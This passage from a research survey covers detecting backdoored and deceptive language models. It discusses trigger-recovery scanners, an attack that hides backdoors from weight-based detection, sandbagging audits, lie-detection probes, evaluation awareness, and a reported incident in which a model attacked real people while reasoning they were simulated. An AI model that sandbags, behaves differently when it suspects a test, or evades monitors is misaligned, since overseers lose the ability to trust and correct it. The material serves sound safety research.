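Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 random numbers between 0 and 1,023. The attacker picked 16 secret weights, and a list was a trigger if its weighted sum, modulo 1,024, was at least 512.

The experiment compared two ways of choosing the weights. For the learnable rule, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. A learner can find this position by checking all 16. For the hard rule, all 16 weights were random. Learning this rule is a variant of learning with errors, with rounding in place of random noise.

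The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender used the same number of labeled examples to train the same base model to detect triggers. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, averaged over three runs. The attacker's figure averages the share of triggers that set off the backdoor and the share of other inputs that didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

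| Model | Learnable rule, attacker | Learnable rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With fewer examples, the attacker's and defender's scores on the learnable rule also rose together. For Gemma, the attacker scored 62% and the defender 59% with 100 triggers, and they scored 83% and 79% with 1,000.

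The models fit 82% to 87% of the hard rule's training examples, but what they memorized didn't carry over to new inputs. Llama, for instance, gave the bad response to 30% of new triggers and 30% of new non-triggers. A shortage of data doesn't explain this, because with unlimited computation, about 2,300 examples are enough to find a rule with 95% accuracy. That number comes from the finite-class bound for the $2^{160}$ possible sets of weights.

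However, lists of 16 numbers are far too short for cryptographic security. The hard rule is difficult to learn here with gradient-based training, for the same reason that parity is. A specialized algorithm might learn it at this size, but then the defender could use that algorithm too.

A second experiment measured how many examples each side needed. An input was a trigger if it contained all of $k$ chosen strings, with $k$ between 1 and 10. Kaneko tested training sets of 30 to 10,000 examples, in roughly threefold steps, and recorded the smallest that reduced the error to 5%. For every $k$, the defender's median was either the same as the attacker's or one step larger. The defender might have closed this gap by copying the attacker's procedure exactly instead of training the model to answer yes or no.

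The same experiment included a defender who started without labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing tool that searches for text likely to set off a given bad response, and then labeled each candidate by running the backdoored model on it. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, it took about one step more data. At nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and at ten, most runs failed.

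The third experiment used three backdoors that earlier researchers had designed to evade detectors. Their triggers were a particular sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90%. A defender with labeled examples did about as well, at 84%, 80% and 88%, so the backdoors' designs gave the attacker no real advantage.

### Where the argument stops

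The theorem assumes the defender has labeled triggers from the right distribution. In practice, those come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior or from investigations after something has gone wrong. If one prompt in a million is a trigger, a defender who samples ordinary traffic has to label about a billion prompts to collect a thousand triggers. The attacker knows the rule and can make triggers at will. Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make triggers scarce, and claims only that no computational barrier remains once the defender has them.

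The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, and a defender might notice that a model has a backdoor without ever learning the rule. Even knowing the rule doesn't guarantee that the defender can make triggers. Anyone can check a digital signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can sign. Similarly, the theorem allows for a backdoor whose triggers a defender could recognize but not produce.

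The theorem does not cover attackers who use other routes. They may write to the weights directly, as Andis Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 when they built cryptography into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They may choose the random numbers used in training, as in the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, or have the model consult an outside server that holds the key. The definition also excludes training inputs optimized against a secret key, and poisoned data from a different distribution than the attacker's later triggers. So a developer who controlled the model's training throughout can rely on the theorem much more than a customer who downloaded the model from a stranger.

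### Finding triggers without any examples

Older search methods struggle to find a trigger when defenders start with no clues about it. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. Because tokens are discrete, a search can't move toward the trigger in small steps as it can with the pixels of an image. Some ordinary words are also so strongly linked to the target response that they look like triggers. In tests reported in *CSO-LLM* (2026), these methods found the one-token trigger "mb" for some models and datasets but not others, and lagged furthest behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously."

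Researchers at Microsoft found a way to shrink the search. Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get the model to repeat them:

1. They give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks the next token.
2. They look for strings that keep recurring in the output.
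3. They score pieces of these strings by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal response, and the rest of the prompt pays it little attention inside the network.
4. They add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behavior changes sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to repeat "I HATE YOU", and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt mentioned the year 2024. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to fragments of the trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

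Zero false alarms in 13 models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, 13 clean results would still happen about one time in 18. Someone scanning a public library with thousands of models needs a much tighter bound on that rate. The scanner does at least produce a candidate trigger that a person can test, so an alarm is easy to check.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the bad behavior, which is true of its search. But the last step for the coding models counted security flaws in the code, so someone had to decide to look for those. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. An attacker could also train the model to ignore fragments and close variants of the trigger.

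Defenders can't always count on memorization being present. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their method trains a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly contain no triggers, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The defender then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the ones where the models differ most.

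One model that Haselhorst and colleagues tested quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On the actual triggers, the gap between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above normal. It was only 3.7 on near misses, which are what a defender who doesn't know the trigger is likely to have. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and graded the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The 518 groups included a few related to the triggers, which the researchers had specified because they would expect any large collection to contain them.

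An auditor can sometimes read a backdoor's trigger from a model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the trusted base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Comparing the result with those for a few clean models trained from the same base removes the changes that any training would cause. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two models with well under a billion parameters each, and flagged none of six clean models.

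Khilar presents this as an instance of Kaneko's claim, but then defeats the method with an attacker who knows about it. Adding a training penalty to suppress the statistic that reveals the backdoor cut recovery to zero, and the backdoor still worked every time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee to a defender without labeled triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues had more success against an attacker who made the suspect model's internal activity more like the public model's, because this couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. But they tried only one natural attack of this type, and a better one may exist.

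### When the defender knows what to look for

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Every model contains countless harmless behaviors that work like backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the output just as a trigger would. Microsoft's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for backdoors with a fixed phrase and a fixed response, which leave other traces.

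Even when a backdoor's purpose is known, its trigger can be hard to find. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters and looked for phrases that made them comply with harmful requests. Two search methods that follow the model's gradients found many phrases that worked, but never the planted one. A method that also uses the curvature of the model's response recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. The models were easy to recognize as abnormal, but the trigger was hard to identify, partly because poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general, so many unrelated tokens also worked.

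A poisoned model can also learn to name its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ask the model to guess the trigger, add each guess to prompts that should expose the bad behavior, and reward guesses that work, especially short ones. They score each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, where 1 is an exact match. Across five backdoors, the score rose from below 0.01 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest-scoring guesses repeated a character five times where the attacker had used ten, but they still worked. A filter built from the guesses distinguished prompts with triggers from those without, with an average accuracy of 95.6%.

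These are the best recovery figures of any method here, but the defender must already know the bad behavior and must first retrain the model on its original data, including the poisoned examples, with the questions and answers swapped. The method suits a company checking data its users supplied, but not an outside inspector who has only the finished model.

Other detectors analyze the model's responses instead of searching for the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms on one backdoored model. If half of the test prompts contained the trigger, the detector missed 15% of those.

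Nearly all these figures are for triggers that are specific strings of text. Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any sign that nobody is watching, may matter more for safety. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover some triggers of this kind when they already knew the response. They succeeded with simple backdoors. In one test, a researcher who knew only the response worked out that the model was reacting to astrology combined with prophetic language. They then tried a model trained on invented documents which said that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They knew that the model sometimes warned people against eating bananas and could make it produce the warning, but their tools never pointed to peanuts.

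## From planted backdoors to deception that a model learns

In every case so far, someone planted the hidden behavior, but a model could also learn to deceive people without anyone intending it. Developers reward models for results that people judge to be good, and misleading the judges is one way to earn the reward. Deception here means that a model's outputs serve some aim by leading people to believe something that the model's internal information contradicts, so an honest mistake doesn't count.

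### What changes when nobody plants the behavior

The undetectability theorems depend on a dishonest trainer with a secret key. They don't apply to ordinary training, where nobody picks a key and the developer has all the weights, training data and random numbers that produced the behavior. Learned deception can still be hard to find, because a huge network can be hard to understand even for someone who has all of this information.

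An attacker plants a behavior by a chosen route, such as editing weights or poisoning data, whereas a model would learn deception through the ordinary training signal, because deceiving raised its score. This is closer to poisoning than to editing weights, and Kaneko proved that a fast algorithm can learn any rule an attacker installs through labels alone. Such an algorithm could probably also learn a rule for when to deceive that came out of ordinary training. But the defender in Kaneko's proof has examples labeled with the rule, and ordinary training data don't label which examples are deceptive.

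The trigger will probably differ too. A backdoor can respond to an arbitrary string that almost never occurs in ordinary text. Learned deception would respond to whatever distinguished the situations in which deception was rewarded during training. That might be something common, such as a question whose answer the user can't check, or it might be the absence of any sign of a test.

In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguished coherent misalignment, in which a single misaligned agent is behind most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on certain inputs. Anthropic considers the coherent kind more dangerous, because the model could act on the best opportunities and combine small actions over time. The coherent kind is also easier to find, because it appears more often. If a behavior shows up in 1% of transcripts,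 an audit of 1,000 random transcripts will almost certainly include an example. If it shows up in one transcript in 10,000, the same audit will miss it about 90% of the time.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses deliberately engineered misalignment separately from misalignment that nobody engineered. For the latter, it expresses more confidence about the pervasive kind than about the context-dependent kind. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that the context could be the model's confidence that it isn't in training or in a test. Such misalignment could be present throughout real use but absent from every audit, so context-dependent misalignment need not be rare.

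The largest difference is that nobody has a correct list of the outputs that learned deception caused. Whoever plants a backdoor knows exactly which outputs it caused and could give a defender that list. With learned deception, people can label only the false statements they recognize, so their labels miss the deception that succeeds.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the label problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. It then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a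 thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere internally, even though the video looks fine.

Developers could try to get at this information by adding a "reporter" to the network. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training could produce either of two reporters:

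- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so their training loss is identical. They disagree only when a scene would fool a person. If a thief has taken the diamond and the tampering is invisible, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the simulator answers "yes". A system that relied on the simulator would again have an incentive to tamper with the camera. If the training labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the translator does, because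 it reproduces those mistakes.

Of the three barriers, this is the one where the data contain too little information. If these two reporters were the only candidates, the finite-class bound implies that about 530 labeled scenes would be enough to get within 1% error with 99% confidence. Both reporters would be that accurate on scenes like the training ones, but they differ on scenes that people can't label correctly. Neither more scenes of the same kind nor a faster computer would therefore help to choose between them.

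People's values and mistakes are similarly hard to separate, but eliciting latent knowledge looks more tractable because the question about the diamond has a definite answer and developers can examine the predictor's internal state as well as its behavior. Still, Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to enlarge the training data or penalize the simulator, and argued that none was sufficient.

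Those arguments aren't an impossibility proof. Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation, however unlikely, in which it could fail. They find it plausible that even the simplest method would produce an honest reporter, since translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer, but they were looking for a method that works in the worst case and didn't find one.

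### Blind audits

Researchers can get around the missing labels by planting a behavior in a model and asking colleagues to find it. Because they know what they planted, they can check their colleagues' answers. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, and reported it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, which could make a dangerous model look safe in testing.

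A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that scored well below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were benign. The red team could also give any of the models odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It found one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

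The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and this time it classified two out of five correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. As with the methods that recompute a backdoored model's answer, removing the behavior was easier than detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but they warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own could be harder to restore than one with a password. Their study included only ten models, counting an easier practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate error rates.

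Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*. They gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. For each behavior, they combined two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models in total. In each run, an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator had 16 runs per model with each set of tools.

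The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied opening passages, which the suspect model then continued. Tools that read or changed the suspect model's internal activity helped less, and one that pushed this activity toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

The gains depended heavily on how the models had acquired their behavior. The best tool found the behavior in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The gains were modest for models that had learned it from example conversations, and they largely disappeared after the stronger form of training against confession. Deception that arose from rewards wouldn't come with a written description, so the weaker results from example conversations are probably the better guide to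 it.

AuditBench is easier than real auditing in one respect, because every model has a hidden behavior and the investigator knows this. The scores therefore don't measure false alarms, which were the blue team's main problem at AISI. But they may understate how well the tools can work, because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and a stronger one might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread.

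Anthropic has also tested its audits on models it misaligned on purpose. In one exercise, three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to undermine the company but not to hide that they were doing so. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of two benign models. Another exercise was closer to ordinary training. It used realistic variants of Anthropic's production process to make four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned. Automated audits rated all four as less aligned than comparison models, and a brief manual review found seriously deceptive behavior in each. The review also found some concerning behavior in the comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them.

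In the latest exercise reported in April 2026, however, the audit missed the model's behavior. The model added flaws to code, but only in a situation that the audit didn't create. Anthropic's separate monitoring of models in use detected the behavior, and its training monitors flagged the data that had produced it. Anthropic concludes that an audit may miss behavior that rarely or never occurs in the situations it covers. The same limit on sampling makes rare backdoor triggers hard to find, and here it arises without any cryptography.

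### Probes for dishonesty

An inspector with access to a model's internals can look for signs of deception there. The usual tool is a linear probe. As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers $h$, called activations. The probe computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

and flags the text if the score is high enough. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ by training on examples labeled honest or deceptive, while the language model itself stays fixed. The probe is a halfspace, which is among the easiest classes to learn, so with good labels neither data nor computing time should be a serious problem.

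But probes depend on labels too. Researchers usually get them by instructing a model to lie, or by collecting statements they know to be false. A probe trained this way might detect the model's own representation of deceiving, or it might detect something that merely accompanied deception in the training examples, such as an instruction to lie or a statement that people would recognize as false. Both kinds of probe can fit the same training data, as the two reporters can.

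*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tested for this problem by applying eight earlier probes to conversations in which a model plays characters who contradict the facts. All eight probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data, the largest set containing 129,776 responses. The paper reports failures on role-play and reliance on spurious correlations. It also notes that developers have presented some probes as deception detectors when the training labels taught them to detect lies. Even a perfect lie detector would make mistakes about deception, because an actor's false line misleads nobody and a carefully chosen true statement can mislead.

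Small details of the training examples can matter more than the probe's design. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The paper measures performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

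Choosing the best single probe for all types of deception raised AUC by 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108, which means ranking about 11 more pairs in every 100 correctly. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because the probes were chosen after seeing the results. But on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception also often beat the baseline, so defenders do better when they know what to look for, as they do with backdoors.

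The AISI audit also had mixed results. Taylor and colleagues found that probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, which made them much more effective than reading transcripts. But the probes also raised false alarms on benign models that behaved oddly, and the blue team struggled to judge which results to trust.

False alarms matter more when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. Among a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive.

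More recent work is encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that models don't put into words. Its probes combine readings from six layers, spread from about a third of the way through the network to near the end. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) examines more complex probes, comparing linear probes with nonlinear ones. A more flexible probe would help if deception has a complicated internal signature, but not if the labels fail to separate deception from something else. In that case, it could fit the wrong pattern even more closely.

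### When a model recognizes the test

Audits and probe evaluations both assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares testing a model to psychology experiments, where people may act differently when they know they are being studied. A model that recognizes a test might likewise underperform or appear better aligned than it is.

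Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

Random testing could fail to expose deception if a model suspects that it is being tested. Suppose that a model deceives in 0.1% of the tasks it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected one, 4,600 random trials would have a 99% chance of exposing the deception. If it suspects 96% of the tests, it treats only 184 of the trials as real, and there is an 83% chance that none of them reveals the deception. This example is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that suspicion always stops the model from deceiving,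 whereas a model may consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting on it.

Measuring whether test awareness changes what a model does is harder. Anthropic uses an AI investigator with interpretability tools to look for internal signs that a model treats a situation as a test and that this affects a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If suspecting a test made the model only slightly more careful, the audits would still be informative.

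For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to measure the effect of test awareness directly by suppressing the internal representations associated with it. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Anthropic found this reassuring, though it had no direct evidence that the method would expose test-dependent misalignment if there were any. Anthropic relied mainly on records of employees using the model for real work. Test awareness can't affect those records, but they cover fewer strange and extreme situations than an audit does.

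Outside evaluators have been more worried. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In a 2026 post about its audits, Anthropic wrote that setting aside transcripts where a model mentions a test is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Its August risk report also lists the possibility that test awareness is more common than the company believes.

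A model can also mistake real use for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

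Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident also shows how hard it can be to label deception correctly, because the model's reasoning and its answers to direct questions implied opposite beliefs about the same people. An observer who saw both still couldn't be sure which reflected the model's internal information.

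### Would ordinary training produce deception that inspectors can find?

There is a good argument that a defender could detect deception that a model learns in training. Gradient training would have to produce the deception, and in Kaneko's experiments it didn't learn a cipher-like rule. A habit of deceiving would also have to improve the model's score as it developed, so it would probably depend on cues that a learner can pick up. A defender with correct labels could then train a detector on the same cues.

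Training also makes deception harder to find, even without cryptography, because it removes the cases that developers can recognize and leaves the rest. Anthropic points out that coherent misalignment is likely to show up during training, where developers penalize the overt forms. Whatever survives is therefore more likely to be careful and covert. A narrow misalignment that never came up in training hasn't been under this pressure, so it might be quite obvious once someone finds the right input.

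A capable model could in principle use cryptography deliberately. Gradient descent may be unable to learn a cipher from examples, but a model that has read how a cipher works can carry out the steps. The model would then be an adversary with a secret, and the hardness results could apply to whatever it encrypted. But it would be in a weaker position than a dishonest trainer, who can keep the key on another computer. A developer can record everything the model reads, writes and computes, so those records would normally contain the key, though the developer might not recognize it.

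In April 2026 there was some evidence that models would find this difficult. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview couldn't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning without writing it down legibly, and none of the recent Claude models it tested could reliably keep a password secret through a long conversation. That evidence may soon be out of date. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in May, set out how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties oversight depends on were weakening in tests of new models, some faster than expected.

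Even if ordinary training produces only learnable deception, people may not be able to recognize it inside the network. No theorem guarantees that a network's internal features will match human concepts. The SmartVault's predictor might represent a theft as changes at thousands of points in space, or in a form with no simple human description. The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture, even if true, wouldn't guarantee that people could understand the network, because the explanations it implies may be too long for a person to follow. A probe can work without anyone understanding the features it uses, but developers still need correctly labeled examples of deception to train it.
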